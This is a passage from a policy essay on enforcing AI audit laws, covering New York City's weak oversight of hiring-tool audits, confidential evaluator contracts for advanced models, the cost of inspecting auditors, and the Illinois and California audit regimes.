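The comptroller also repeated the department's own checks. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditor's independence or the quality of its data and methods. City staff had largely not used their written procedure for such reviews or the technology office they could consult. The city took the companies' names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union rather than identifying them itself.

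*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the first months of New York City's Local Law 144, looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An outsider therefore can't tell a violation from an exemption.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to check whether employers renew their audits each year, but declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations that the comptroller had found. The law also gives the department no way to act against a bad auditor.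 The department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lets the public report employers, and the penalties also apply to employers. An auditor that wasn't independent could lose one client but keep its others.

### Who would notice a bad audit

The people at risk from a bad audit of an advanced AI model usually don't know that the audit took place, whereas rejected applicants in New York at least know that a tool may have judged them. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators nearly always work under confidential contracts, that some developers don't name them, and that even regulators can rarely see the terms. Illinois will publish only redacted reports. Rival evaluators who could spot a weak test therefore can't read it, so complaints will have to come mostly from the auditor's own staff.

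The researchers' letter on evaluators suggests getting around this by giving several evaluation groups the same access to a model. If one group finds a danger that another missed, somebody outside the developer will know. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality. Neither step would need a new agency, but both need developers to agree or a law to compel them.

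Without complaints, a regulator has to inspect. Suppose a state examines each of its 40 registered AI auditors once a year, and each examination takes two inspectors three weeks. That is 240 weeks of work, or about six full-time inspectors. At $250,000 each for salary and overhead, they would cost $1.5 million a year. Under California's method of funding its register, the 40 auditors would each pay $37,500. Under Illinois's method, the large developers would pay instead, at about $167,000 each if there were nine. By comparison, the PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025.

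No AI auditing law yet provides for a team like that. In Illinois, large developers must send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security about every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Nine developers would send the agency 36 summaries a year. The agency usually deals with disasters and security threats, so it would need to hire AI specialists just to understand the summaries, and judging the auditors would be harder still.

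The law also lags behind the market. Anthropic has begun giving METR's staff the kind of access an employee has, works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and is talking to several other organizations, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Other developers have also pledged to hire outside auditors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these evaluators as working without uniform rules and with much less power than the companies. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and nobody in California has to register until 2029. By then some firms will have audited the same developers for two years or more, and a regulator that removed one would disrupt an established relationship.

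California's agency could start accepting complaints as soon as the register opens, a year before registration becomes compulsory, and ask each applicant about past audits and sanctions. It could also test its complaint line by calling it.
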